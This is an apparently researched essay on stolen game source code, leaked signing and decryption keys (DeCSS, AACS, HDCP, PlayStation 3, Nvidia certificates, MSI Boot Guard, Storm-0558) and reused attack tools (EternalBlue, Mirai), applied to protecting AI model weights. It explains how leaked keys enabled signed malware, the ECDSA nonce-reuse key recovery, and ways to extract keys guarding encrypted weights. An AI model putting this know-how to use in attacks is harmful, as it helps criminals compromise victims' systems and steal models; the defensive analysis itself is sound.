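A ransomware gang called HelloKitty copied files, including source code, from CD Projekt Red, the Polish studio behind The Witcher 3 and Cyberpunk 2077, and encrypted some of its machines on 8 February 2021. The studio had intact backups, according to Security Affairs' *CD Projekt Red game maker discloses ransomware attack*, and refused to negotiate. A day after it disclosed the attack, the code of its card game Gwent was online and an auction for the rest had begun, according to Inven Global's *Cyberpunk 2077's hacked and stolen source code reportedly sold*.

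The sellers closed the auction on 11 February, saying they had accepted an offer from outside the forum on condition that they distribute the code no further. MCV's *CD Projekt Red’s stolen data has reportedly been sold* couldn't establish how much money had changed hands. But on 10 June the studio confirmed that the data was circulating despite its takedown notices, according to PC Gamer's *CD Projekt confirms stolen source code is being circulated online* (2021).

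The auction seems more likely to have failed than to have found a buyer. The only evidence of a sale is the sellers' own announcement, and they had an obvious reason to make one. If there was a buyer, they paid for exclusivity and didn't get it.

Exclusive access to an easily copied file is hard to sell, because the buyer can't check that the thief has deleted the original, and the thief can sell it again or publish it later. A legitimate studio that bought the code would also expose itself to a lawsuit. The most plausible buyers were therefore the victims, and both refused.

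By 2024 the asking price had fallen sharply. The gang's founder returned under the name HelloGookie with a 750-gigabyte archive on BitTorrent and promised to release passwords for parts of it with every $10,000 in donations. Cyberpunk 2077 came last, at $40,000, which was less than 1% of what a bidder could have paid for everything in 2021. Donors hadn't reached that amount when heise's *Ransomware* appeared. Reports in 2021 had suggested that anybody who wanted the files could already get the passwords, which may be why donations came slowly.

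Toulas, a reporter for the security news site BleepingComputer, spoke to a developer called sventek, whose group had a version of The Witcher 3 running. The leak included ready-made programs that could start a developers' version, and the group was still working on compiling the game itself, although news reports said it had already done so from the leaked code. Sventek put the leaked data at 450 gigabytes, perhaps because some of the archive was still locked. The leak also included SDKs for several consoles, which are build tools that hobbyists can't normally get.

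Sventek also said the group had compiled Cyberpunk 2077 earlier and was behind the Grand Theft Auto V leak. If so, some of the few people able to use one leaked engine also spread another.

### Grand Theft Auto V on the wrong machines

In 2022, Arion Kurtaj, a teenage member of the Lapsus$ gang, stole the code from Rockstar Games, which makes the Grand Theft Auto series. He was on bail in a hotel and used an Amazon Fire Stick, the hotel television and a phone, according to the BBC's *Lapsus$: GTA 6 hacker handed indefinite hospital order*. In September 2022, BleepingComputer reported that the hacker was seeking offers above $10,000 for the code on Telegram, a messaging service.

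Abrams, also of BleepingComputer, reported the full leak on Christmas Eve 2023. The leaker reportedly wanted to stop swindlers who were cheating modders (hobbyists who alter games) by claiming to have the code. According to TechSpot, the first download link, on Discord, disappeared quickly, but people shared another through Tor, a network that hides a server's location.

SiliconANGLE's *GTA V source code allegedly leaked* (2023), published the next day, did not authenticate the files, but Abrams examined them and thought they looked genuine. Their size is still disputed. ARY News mentions a 4-gigabyte file and rumours of 200 gigabytes. Art files could account for the difference, but Rockstar never gave a figure.

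Hobbyists wanted the code mainly to run the game on machines that Rockstar had never supported. By 28 March 2024, one group had reached a loading screen on the Nintendo Switch, interrupted by error messages, according to GameSpot's *GTA 5 Modders Reportedly Trying To Make Switch And Android Ports* (2024). The fan site GTA BOOM reported that a group called Superstar South later got the game running there, though not well. Another team, Paralympics Productions, had a native version by September 2026. It took up 49 gigabytes and required players to run the console's processor faster than Nintendo intended, according to KOCPC's *A legendary player used reverse engineering to successfully port GTA V* (2026).

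So a presentable Switch version took about 32 months, even though the code was free and anyone could buy the art. Few people were both able to adapt the program to much weaker hardware and willing to do it unpaid.

It was also much easier to stop those people than to stop the files from spreading. On 20 September 2026 the team's leader, known as Mojso, dared Rockstar to enforce its rule against unofficial ports. Three days later Discord closed the team's server for copyright infringement. VGC's *Modder who taunted ‘try me Rockstar’ with GTA 5 Switch port* (2026) reports that by 28 September lawyers for Take-Two, Rockstar's parent company, had been in touch and Mojso had cancelled the project. The team had also been trying to make the game's online mode work, but that would have run on Rockstar's servers, where Rockstar decides who may connect.

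A version of GTA V that ran in a web browser appeared in early October and vanished within hours. Its makers reportedly used the leaked source code, but Van der Sar notes in *Take-Two Targets Hundreds of GTA V Mobile Ports on GitHub* that this is unconfirmed. Other developers needed only days to turn the browser version into apps for phones and Macs, because its makers had already done the hard part. A project on GitHub offered the complete 21.2-gigabyte game, including the art.

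Take-Two sent GitHub four notices in November, counting 263 forks of one project and 349 of another. Most of the projects contained no game files, and their developers told users to supply their own. Take-Two argued that such a disclaimer doesn't protect developers who knowingly help others infringe. This argument looks weaker since *Cox v. Sony*, in which the Supreme Court held that knowledge alone is not enough for liability. A court might still decide that these programs were made for piracy. GitHub disabled the main projects, but at least one port that Take-Two hadn't named was still online.

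### Grand Theft Auto VI

Grand Theft Auto VI went on sale for consoles on 19 November 2026. That night, a leaker called Cyberleek released about 200 gigabytes of an Xbox version (Park, 2026, *Cyberleek drops what they claim is a near-complete GTA 6 Xbox build*). The leaker held back the executable, the program file that starts the game, and promised to release it on 23 November, or earlier if a cryptocurrency token reached a market value of 15 million (Parreno, 2026, *Cyberleek Is Leaking GTA 6's XBOX Build*).

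HelloGookie had done much the same with passwords. Both leakers gave away the bulky files and tried to make money from a small missing part needed to use them. Cyberleek didn't need a buyer for the code, only publicity for the token. *Cyberleek Releases GTA 6 Xbox Build File* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the executable was out by 24 November, though this is a weak source.

On 21 November, a project called Leonida appeared on GitHub to make the Xbox version of GTA 6 run on an ordinary PC. It included no game files, so users had to supply the leaked ones (Faisal, 2026, *Take-Two Kills GTA 6 PC Port Leonida With a DMCA Strike*). About three days later, GitHub disabled the project and all its forks, 3,007 repositories in total (Output Lag, 2026, *GTA 6’s unofficial PC port lasted three days*).

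*GTA 6 Publisher Takes Down 3,007 Unofficial PC Projects After $3.79B Launch* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that other modders have continued with AI-assisted versions. They are starting from a compiled console game, which is harder to adapt than source code. If AI makes adapting compiled games practical, a lack of skill will limit the use of leaked games much less than it did for the Switch teams, and a leak of source code will matter less because the compiled game will be nearly as useful. A few weeks after the leak, it is too early to say whether these versions will work well.

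### Rivals, cheats and lost sales

Reports on these leaks don't name any studio that shipped the stolen code. A studio might hide it successfully, since people can learn little about a game's source code from the compiled version. But a studio would also gain little from using it. A studio with its own engine would have to rebuild its tools around the stolen one. A studio without an engine can license a commercial one with documentation and support, whereas it would have to use Frostbite without help from EA's engineers.

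Cheat makers have more reason to use leaked source code, because it shows how a game stores players' positions and what its servers check. Willison noted in 2003 that cheating was the biggest concern about the Half-Life 2 leak. According to KitGuru, players in 2020 also worried that attackers could use the leaked Counter-Strike code to take over their computers. At least one fan project shut down as a precaution. Valve reviewed the code and found no reason for alarm. Valve had an interest in calming its customers, but attackers had already had two years to use the same code.

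Cheat makers may still have used the leaks. They sell cheats quietly and can also develop them from the compiled game, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a cheat's author had the source code.

The claim that the leak delayed Half-Life 2 is only partly plausible. Valve had promised the game for September 2003 and had already missed that date when the code appeared. The game came out in November 2004, as Kotaku notes. Dealing with the break-in probably accounts for some of the 14-month delay.

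The firmest figure for damage comes from the case against Kurtaj, where Rockstar told the court it had spent $5 million and thousands of hours of staff time recovering from the hack. This is Rockstar's own estimate for the whole break-in, including the theft of 90 clips of Grand Theft Auto VI, so the share due to the source code is unknown. In 2022, Rockstar had said it expected no long-term effect on its projects, according to GAMINGbible (2022), and EA expected no effect on its games or business.

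Lost sales are harder to find. Valve said its leak had done great financial harm. Techgage doubted this because the game sold extremely well and the leaked version was broken and incomplete. Kurtaj's lawyers made a similar argument, citing the 128 million views that the Grand Theft Auto VI trailer drew in four days. A game's success doesn't prove that a leak lost it no sales, since it might have sold even more without the leak. Techgage's point about the broken version is stronger, because few people who wanted the finished game would have accepted that version as a substitute.

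## Leaked signing and decryption keys

Take-Two could get a port of Grand Theft Auto V cancelled, but it couldn't make the leaked code stop working. The owner of a leaked signing key can sometimes make the key useless, because it works only while other people's devices accept it. Decryption keys are harder to withdraw, and a few signing keys are effectively permanent because the devices that check them can't be changed.

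### Signing and decrypting

A manufacturer's secret signing key is also called its private key, and the matching number in its devices is the public key. With RSA, one of the most widely used methods, a signature works like this:

1. The manufacturer computes the program's hash, or fingerprint, as a number h.
2. It raises h to the power d, its private key, and divides by a large public number n. The remainder, s = h^d mod n, is the signature.
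3. It ships the program and s together.
4. The customer's device computes the hash for itself. It then raises s to the power e, the public key, and again takes the remainder after dividing by n. If the result equals the hash, the device runs the program.

For example, let n be 33, e be 3 and d be 7. If the hash is 4, the manufacturer computes 4^7 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. That remainder is the signature. The device computes 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. This matches the hash, so the signature is valid. In practice n has more than 600 digits, and nobody has publicly shown how to work out d from e and n at that size.

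The device checks only the arithmetic, so anyone who obtains d can sign a program in the manufacturer's name, and the signature will be as valid as one the manufacturer made.

A decryption key works without anyone having to accept it. A person with the key to a film, the disc and suitable software can make an unscrambled copy, which needs no key. After a leak, the key's owner can encrypt future discs differently but can't protect those already sold.

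### DeCSS in court

The first famous leak of this kind involved CSS, the scrambling system on DVDs. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, published DeCSS, a program that unscrambled them. The DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), which licensed CSS, sued in California that December. One of the defendants was Andrew Bunner, who had posted DeCSS on a website.

*DVD CCA v. Bunner* took four years. The DVD Copy Control Association argued that CSS was a trade secret, and in January 2000 a trial court ordered the defendants to stop publishing it. An appeals court lifted the order on free-speech grounds. In 2003 the California Supreme Court held that free speech doesn't rule out such an order if the information is a trade secret, and sent the case back. In February 2004 the appeals court found that the association hadn't shown this, because DeCSS had spread so fast and so widely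 that CSS had probably stopped being secret before the association asked for the order. The association had tried to drop the case before that ruling.

The film studios did better in New York, where they sued the hacker magazine *2600* under the DMCA's ban on tools for getting around copy protection. That ban applies whether or not the tool is secret. The judge ordered the magazine to remove DeCSS and its links to other copies, even though copies were already widespread, partly because denying the studios' request would have rewarded people for spreading the program quickly. An appeals court upheld the order in 2001.

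A court could therefore still give orders to a named defendant after wide publication, if the owner sued under the right law. But the New York order didn't make DeCSS hard to find, and the California courts wouldn't treat information as secret once it was public.

### The AACS disc key

AACS, the successor to CSS, was used on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, and its designers planned for leaks. Each player uses its own device keys and a block of data on the disc to work out how to decrypt the film. If a player's keys leak, the licensing body changes the block on new discs so that the leaked keys can't decrypt those discs.

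In February 2007 a member of Doom9, a forum about copying discs, found a 16-byte "processing key", an intermediate number in this calculation. With the right program, it could decrypt most of the discs then on sale, according to *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* (2007), a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. The post describes earlier attacks as much more cumbersome, because somebody had to buy each film and extract a separate key for it.

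The key stayed on a few websites for about two months without attracting much attention. In April the licensing body began sending demand letters, arguing that the key was itself a tool for getting around copy protection. Thousands of people responded by reposting it. Princeton CITP's *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key* reports that Digg, a site where users voted on links, deleted posts containing the key, but users submitted new ones faster than its staff could remove them. For a while on 1 May, the whole front page was about the key. That night Digg gave up removing the posts, and its founder posted the key himself.

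Within days the key had appeared on more than a million pages, according to Boing Boing's *New AACS processing key leaks onto the net* (2007). Figures like this come from search engines, which can count one site many times, so the number of people involved was probably much smaller. The timing is still good evidence that the letters caused most of the spread. A model's weights would be harder to copy in protest because they are too large to fit in a comment or on a T-shirt.

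Revocation was slower. Player manufacturers were entitled to 90 days' notice to update their products, and the first discs that rejected the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May, about three months after the first player key appeared. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reports that the new discs rejected those keys. But SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, had secretly extracted a key from another player and kept it in reserve. It switched to that key before the official release date. By 30 May Doom9 had also published a new processing key.

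### Revocation as a race

Princeton CITP's *AACS* had modelled this contest earlier that year. Suppose attackers break a new player every C days on average. The extra revenue that a film earns from copy protection is highest on release and then declines exponentially, with a time constant of L days. Each time the attackers use a broken player, they destroy the protection on existing discs, but the licensing body can then block that player on future ones. If both sides play as well as possible, the studios keep about this share of the value of protection:

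C / (C + L)

A simplified case gives the same fraction. If attackers copy a film T days after its release, the studio has already collected 1 − e^(−T/L) of the film's value. When T follows an exponential distribution with mean C, the average of e^(−T/L) is L / (C + L), so the studio keeps C / (C + L) on average. If attackers need three weeks per player and films earn most of their money over twelve weeks, the studio keeps 3/15, or 20%. The post's guess was weeks for C and months for L.

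One reader objected that the formula makes protection worthless when C is zero, yet studios still put CSS on DVDs after anyone could break it immediately, presumably because many customers wouldn't go looking for copying software. The objection is fair. Inconveniencing copiers has some value, as it did for NovelAI when links to its leaked model stopped working.

### The HDCP master key

HDCP protects video on its way from a player to a screen. The licensor of its first version held a master key of about 11 kilobytes, a 40-by-40 grid of 56-bit numbers. The licensor gave every device a public ID, with 20 ones and 20 zeros, and a set of secret numbers, which it calculated by adding the rows of the grid selected by the ID.

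To set up a connection, two devices exchange IDs. Each then uses the other's ID to select some of its own secret numbers and adds them up. If M is the grid and u and v are the IDs, one device computes uMv and the other computes vMu. The results are equal because the grid is symmetric, and the devices use this shared result to scramble the video.

In September 2010 somebody anonymously posted the HDCP master key on Pastebin, a site for sharing text. Intel, which had developed HDCP, soon confirmed that the key worked. The source may not have been an insider, because researchers had shown in 2001 that anyone with the secret numbers from about 40 devices could calculate the master key.

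HDCP also has a blacklist for compromised devices, but it is useless against anyone with the master key, who can calculate working keys for any of about 138 billion possible IDs, including the ID of a television that thousands of honest customers own. Intel threatened to sue anyone who made unlicensed chips. In 2011 a German university group built a working interception device from a circuit board that cost about €200.

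The leak probably did little to increase film piracy, since people could already copy the discs. The HDCP licensor's lasting remedy was a redesigned second version, with different keys, for new equipment.

### The PlayStation 3 key

Sony's PlayStation 3 ran only programs that Sony had signed. Nobody had to steal the private key, because Sony's signatures gave it away. Its signing method, ECDSA, needs a fresh random number for each signature:

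s = (h + r × x) / k

Here h is the program's hash, x the private key, k the random number and r a public number calculated from k. All the arithmetic uses remainders, as in RSA. Sony used the same k every time. Anyone with two signatures, s₁ and s₂, could subtract one equation from the other, which removes x and gives k:

k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

The private key then follows from x = (s₁ × k − h₁) / r.

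A group called fail0verflow presented the flaw at a hacker conference in Berlin in December 2010. Days later the American programmer George Hotz published a key for a lower layer of the console's software. Owners could then install modified system software. Some wanted it to run Linux, a feature Sony had removed in spring 2010, and others wanted it to run pirated games.

Sony sued Hotz in January 2011 and obtained a court order against further distribution. While the case was pending, a Twitter account that Sony used for advertising reposted the key, apparently because whoever ran it didn't recognise the number. Hotz settled within three months of being sued and agreed to stay away from Sony's products.

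The technical response achieved more than the lawsuit. Sony issued system software with new keys and required current software for online play, so owners had to choose between running a modified system and playing online. But consoles left on the old software still accepted the old key, and Sony had to change the hardware of later models to fix the vulnerability at the lowest level.

### Nvidia's certificates

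The leak from Nvidia, the American chip company, is the best-recorded case of criminals using leaked signing keys. The thieves were Lapsus$, the gang that broke into Rockstar later in 2022. Nvidia dated the incident to 23 February 2022 and said the intruder had begun leaking credentials and company information, according to a statement reported in Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*.

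Threatpost (2022) put the theft at one terabyte of data, including hardware designs, drivers and employees' login details. Lapsus$ asked for $1 million and a share of a fee in return for a way to bypass Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining. It also demanded that Nvidia publish its drivers' source code, and set a deadline of 4 March.

The files included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular publisher. Windows trusts the authority, so it also trusts publishers that are new to it. The certificates leaked with their private keys, which allowed thieves to sign new files as Nvidia.

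ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) reports that the first signed malware appeared one day after the leak. It included Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from a computer's memory, and programs for controlling a machine remotely. Researchers found the samples on VirusTotal, where people upload files for scanning. Some of the earliest samples may have been experiments, so they show how quickly people could use the certificates but aren't necessarily evidence of attacks.

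**The exception for old certificates.** One of the certificates had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018. Expiry alone can't make a driver invalid, because otherwise hardware would stop working on the day its maker's certificate ran out. Publishers therefore usually add a timestamp, in which a third party confirms when they signed the file.

Windows required a timestamp on signatures made with certificates issued after 29 July 2015 but accepted signatures from older certificates without one, as the researcher Bill Demirkapi explained in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022). A thief could therefore sign a driver in 2022 with a certificate from 2011, and Windows would accept it without proof of when it was signed.

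Microsoft used the same cut-off in a stricter rule it introduced in 2016, under which Windows 10 would load a new kernel driver only if Microsoft itself had signed it. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and a driver running there can shut down almost anything, including antivirus software. Microsoft's *Driver Signing Policy* exempts computers upgraded from an earlier version of Windows, computers with a startup protection called Secure Boot switched off, and drivers whose certificate dated from before 29 July 2015. The newer Nvidia certificate was dated two days before that cut-off, so drivers signed with it were exempt.

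**Cuba ransomware.** From early May 2022, Unit 42 (2022), a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw the gang behind Cuba ransomware using a driver signed with a leaked Nvidia certificate. An unsigned program copied the driver onto the victim's computer and started it. The driver then shut down any running program whose name matched a list of security products. With those products disabled, the gang could encrypt the victim's files.

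The gang named 27 more victims on its leak site in the period Unit 42 covered, up to July, but it isn't known how many of those attacks involved the Nvidia driver. A later advisory from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, repeats Unit 42's finding without adding separate evidence.

The gang had other ways to do the same thing. Before the leak it had exploited a flaw in a genuine driver from the antivirus company Avast. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* (2022) lists 11 related drivers that people uploaded to VirusTotal between July and October 2022:

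| Signature on the driver | Number of drivers |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's own hardware programme | 7 |
| Zhuhai Liancheng Technology | 2 |
| Beijing JoinHope Image Technology | 1 |
| Nvidia, from the leak | 1 |

Criminals had somehow got Microsoft to sign their drivers, and those signatures were more useful than the expired ones from Nvidia. The Nvidia leak made signed malware cheaper and faster to produce for some months, but the Cuba gang would very likely have attacked many of the same victims without it.

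The longest record of the certificates' use comes from MalwareBazaar, a public database of malware samples. The researcher Florian Roth wrote a detection rule for files that carry the leaked Nvidia certificate and were compiled after 1 March 2022. The database lists 45 sightings, the first on 7 March 2022 and the latest on 19 March 2026, an average of slightly less than one a month.

The date condition excludes most of Nvidia's genuine old software, so a match is good reason for suspicion. But the rule counts files, not attacks. One gang may have produced several of the 45 files, and each file may have hit many victims or none. The database also contains only what people choose to upload, so the real number of malicious files could be much larger.

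Individual matches have weaknesses too. A program's author can hide it from the rule by giving it a false compilation date. Somebody can also paste Nvidia's certificate onto a file without the leaked private key, though the signature won't be valid. The 2026 sighting might be a 2022 file that somebody uploaded late. The record shows only that files carrying the certificate were still turning up, in small numbers, four years after the leak.

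### MSI and Storm-0558

In spring 2023 a ransomware gang called Money Message stole data from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and published it after failing to get a ransom. The security company Binarly found private keys in the files. Some were used to sign firmware (the built-in software that starts a computer) for 57 MSI products, and others were for Intel Boot Guard on 116 products.

Boot Guard checks the firmware before anything else runs. The manufacturer permanently records a fingerprint of its public key in the chipset by blowing tiny fuses, so that attackers can't replace it. MSI can't replace it either, so the affected computers will always accept firmware signed with the leaked keys. An attacker still needs a way to write to the firmware chip, which usually requires physical access to the computer or existing control of it. No major attack using these keys has become public, but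 malware in firmware is hard to find, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such attack happened.

The other important case of 2023 was a private theft. A group of Chinese hackers that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had obtained a key from 2016 that Microsoft used to sign login tokens for personal accounts. Mail servers accept these small files as proof that someone has logged in. Because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's servers also accepted tokens signed with this key for company and government accounts.

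From May 2023 the group read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department and the Commerce Department. Nobody noticed that the key had been stolen. State Department staff discovered the intrusion in June because they had set an alert for unusual access to mailboxes. A US government review in 2024 found that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had got the key.

If the group had used the key less, or against customers who didn't pay for detailed logs, it might have kept its access much longer. A thief with stolen weights wouldn't need to contact the owner's servers, so the owner would be much less likely to discover the theft this way.

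### Where revocation reaches

To revoke a leaked key, its owner must learn of the leak, someone must then add the key to a list of untrusted keys or replace it, and every device that checks the key must receive and apply the change. If any step fails, the key keeps working on the affected devices.

| Leaked key | Where the check takes place | What revocation missed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft account key | Microsoft's own servers | email the hackers had already read |
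| Nvidia certificates | Windows computers | computers without the relevant updates |
| PlayStation 3 key | the console | consoles kept on old software |
| AACS processing key | players, using data on each disc | every disc already sold |
| HDCP master key | players and screens | all equipment limited to the first version |
| MSI Boot Guard keys | fuses in the chipset | every affected computer |

Microsoft controlled the servers that accepted Storm-0558's tokens, so it could block the key everywhere within three weeks of the State Department's report. It had far less control in the Nvidia case. A certificate authority can publish a list of revoked certificates, but a computer keeps trusting a revoked certificate until it receives the updated list. Windows loads many drivers before it has an internet connection, so it relies on lists delivered with updates.

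Microsoft also had a reason to hesitate, because blocking the certificates outright might have disabled older, genuine Nvidia drivers (Tyson, *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*). Microsoft's David Weston advised administrators to write their own rules about which Nvidia drivers to allow, but a security engineer told Threatpost that most Windows users couldn't do this.

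Microsoft could block individual malicious drivers more easily, since few honest users depend on them. It revoked a batch in its July 2023 monthly update, according to Sophos' *Microsoft revokes malicious drivers in Patch Tuesday culling* (2023). Criminals can then sign a new driver, which somebody has to find and report.

The general exception for old certificates lasted until 2026. In *Advancing Windows driver security*, Waxman (2026) announced that from the April update Windows would by default stop trusting kernel drivers from the old signing programme. Microsoft had closed the programme in 2021, and all its certificates had expired. The change covers Windows Server 2025 and recent versions of Windows 11, but an allow list exempts widely used drivers that Microsoft considers reputable.

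Even on those systems, the block starts only after a trial period of 100 hours of use and at least three restarts, or two on a server. If Windows detects a driver during the trial that the new rule would block, it lets the driver load and restarts the trial, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*. This protects people with old printers, but it also means that a computer regularly loading a malicious driver with a stolen Nvidia signature could stay in the trial period indefinitely, unless antivirus software removes the driver. The policy doesn't apply to ordinary programs, which run outside the kernel.

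### Why weights have no revocation

All of these remedies depend on someone or something checking the key, but model weights work without any such check. A computer multiplies them by its input to produce an answer, and the calculation is the same whether the user has a licence or stole the file.

The developer could build a check into the official software, but the thief doesn't have to use it. Outsiders wrote llama.cpp within days of the LLaMA leak, and they would have had no reason to include a call to Meta's servers. In this respect leaked weights resemble a decrypted film, because the developer can protect the next release but the leaked copy continues to work.

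The formula for AACS also applies to a developer's commercial losses from leaked model weights. If the developer replaces its models quickly, L is short, and it may earn most of a model's value before a leak. Mistral was in roughly this position with Miqu. But the formula measures only lost revenue. If a leaked model can help someone build a weapon, it is no less dangerous after the developer replaces it with a better one.

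The most practical proposal is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area of a processor. The processor first sends a key server a signed report identifying the chip and the software it is running. If the report passes the server's checks, the server sends the decryption key to the protected area. The owner can later tell the server to stop sending the key. RAND recommended this approach for protecting weights while a model is in use.

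Encryption might well have prevented some of the earlier leaks. Anlatan's intruder would have taken an unreadable file if the key had been stored elsewhere, and the employee who leaked Miqu would have had nothing useful to upload. Encryption would have suited LLaMA less well, because Meta wanted researchers to examine and retrain the model, which required readable weights.

Encrypted model weights have the same weakness that defeated AACS, because a customer who runs the model has both the locked file and, somewhere inside the hardware, the key. In 2025 researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to watch the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that sign the processor's reports from Intel machines, and other secrets from AMD machines, such as signing keys used by software inside the protected area. An attacker with a report-signing key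 can pretend to be a protected processor and ask the key server for the weights. The attack requires physical access, so encryption should be considerably stronger in a developer's guarded data centre than on a customer's premises. In either place, one successful extraction produces an unencrypted copy that no key server can control.

**Hardware-locked weights.** Other designs change the weights themselves so that they work only on a chip with a secret key. In a simple version, the chip multiplies the result of each artificial neuron by +1 or −1 according to the key:

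output = k × (w × input)

On an ordinary chip, about half the signs come out wrong and the model produces nonsense. But a thief who learns the key can multiply the weights by it in advance and then run the model without the special chip. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a key value of −1 would be stored as −0.5. Even without the key, further training might repair the model for much less than it cost to make, especially if the thief has suitable data.

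**Licensed chips.** A third idea is to control the hardware rather than the weights. AI processors would stop or slow down unless they regularly received a signed licence. This comes closest to real revocation because the processor checks for a valid licence, and it could matter for models with a trillion parameters, which few people can run on anything else. However, a processor does much the same arithmetic for every model, so it can't easily detect a stolen one, particularly after quantisation or merging. The authorities would have to know who was using the weights and withdraw that person's licences.

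Chips already in use would escape the licensing requirement, as the old PlayStations did, and small models would run on laptops and phones anyway. The issuer would also need a private key to sign licences, and anyone who stole that key could license every chip that accepted it.

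## Leaked attack tools and the groups that reused them

Criminals who had Nvidia's leaked certificates still needed malware to sign. Other leaks gave criminals the malware itself or its source code. Researchers have counted the reuse of four such tools in detail: Mirai, which takes over internet-connected cameras and routers; EternalBlue, which breaks into Windows computers; and the ransomware programs Babuk and LockBit 3.0. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can charge for the key.

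These counts come from files and network traffic in real attacks, so they include users who would never announce that they had used a leaked tool. The accuracy of the counts depends on how well researchers can tell which attacks used the tool.

### How researchers link malware to a leak

A malicious file from a victim's computer is a compiled program, usually with no sign of who wrote it. One way to trace it is to look for code it shares with known programs. SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* describes how the security company compiled Babuk's leaked source and compared suspicious programs with the result, function by function. The company found programs to compare by searching for an ungrammatical message, "Doesn't encrypted files", which two programmers are unlikely to write independently.

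Settings are another clue, because attackers who use the same tool still have to enter their own server addresses, passwords or ransom notes. Liu and Wang (2018), in *Tracking Mirai variants*, sorted more than 32,000 Mirai samples partly by the configurations they extracted. A file can also record when it was compiled, and Kaspersky's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* used these dates to separate files made with the leaked LockBit builders from files made with other, unknown builders.

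Mirai is also recognisable from its network traffic. Each packet it sends in search of new victims contains a number that should be random but always equals the target's address. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues monitored 4.7 million unused internet addresses for seven months and recorded about 370 billion packets. A match happens by chance about once in 4.3 billion packets, so they expected about 86 matches but found 116.2 billion.

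Few links between leaked code and later attacks are that certain. Reports attributed ESXiArgs, a ransomware campaign in February 2023, to Babuk's code, but SentinelOne found that the two had little in common except a freely available encryption library. It also found a program that resembled both Babuk and the REvil gang's ransomware, but REvil's version had been in use since June 2021, three months before Babuk's code leaked.

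A skilled programmer can rewrite leaked code until it is unrecognisable, so the counts probably overrepresent beginners. Security companies also mainly see what happens to their own customers, and SentinelOne notes that researchers pay much more attention to Windows than to other systems.

Counting internet addresses instead of infected devices would have exaggerated Mirai's size by a factor of about 90, because home connections often change address. Mirai's messages came from 55.4 million addresses, but at its peak only about 600,000 devices were infected at once.

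### EternalBlue

On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other hacking tools, apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency. A month earlier, Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited, but many people hadn't installed the update.

Attackers began using the tools within days of the leak. By 25 April, researchers had reported more than 200,000 computers infected with DoublePulsar, another of the leaked tools, which lets an attacker back into a computer (mnemonic, 2017). Check Point (2017) put the total at over 400,000 before the first famous attack, but couldn't tell whether one attacker or many were responsible.

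Some of the earliest users of the leaked tools wanted only processing power. The security company Proofpoint traced Adylkuzz, a program that mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers, to as early as 24 April, according to IBTimes UK. The antivirus company ESET (2017) saw a second mining campaign begin about four days later, using off-the-shelf mining software.

WannaCry, a self-spreading ransomware program, appeared on 12 May, four weeks after the leak. *EternalBlue* (Kulkarni, Patil and colleagues, 2018) reports that it infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries, including machines in hospitals. NotPetya, a destructive program that posed as ransomware, appeared on 27 June. Together they caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). The US government later attributed WannaCry to North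 Korea and NotPetya to the Russian military, so the two most damaging users of the leaked tools were probably states.

At least one espionage group had related tools before the public did. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that the Buckeye group, which Axios links to China, was using a version of DoublePulsar by March 2016 that differed from the one that later leaked. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt it from network traffic captured during an American attack.

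People were still using EternalBlue years later. ESET (2018) reported that attempts to use it fell to hundreds a day after WannaCry, then rose again from September 2017. Two years after the leak, ESET was blocking hundreds of thousands of attempts a day, though some may have come from companies testing their own networks (ESET, 2019). ESET (2019) also reported that APT28, an espionage group, had used EternalBlue against hotel Wi-Fi networks.

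WannaCry still attacked more users than any other named ransomware family in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics*. It accounted for 7.14% of the users attacked by ransomware, or about 5,100 of 71,860. Because WannaCry spreads on its own, most of these attempts probably came from old infected computers that nobody had cleaned, rather than from criminals who still choose it.

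### Mirai

Mirai infects devices that still use the factory password and joins them into a botnet, a group of machines under one attacker's control. The attacker can then knock a website offline by having all the machines send it traffic at once. Mirai's author, who used the name Anna-senpai, posted the source code on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016. This release was deliberate, unlike the other three. According to Softpedia's *Mirai botnet continues to grow after source code leak* (2016), Anna-senpai hoped that other people's botnets would help hide the original.

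Other criminals had made their own variants by 19 October, when Softpedia published that report. Two days later, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Amazon, Netflix and Twitter hard to reach. Antonakakis and colleagues traced the attack to control servers that shared nothing with the original botnet's. The attacker may have been targeting PlayStation's servers, which used Dyn.

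Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 separate sets of Mirai control servers, though one operator could have run several. The operators' targets included many game servers and closely resembled those of services that attack websites for a fee. The operators also attacked each other, targeting 47 of the 484 addresses used by Mirai's control servers.

Operators didn't need to improve the code to succeed. The botnet behind the Dyn attack apparently had the most infected devices, although its malware samples showed no sign of further development. Another operator kept adding passwords, but its botnet ranked only 19th of 33.

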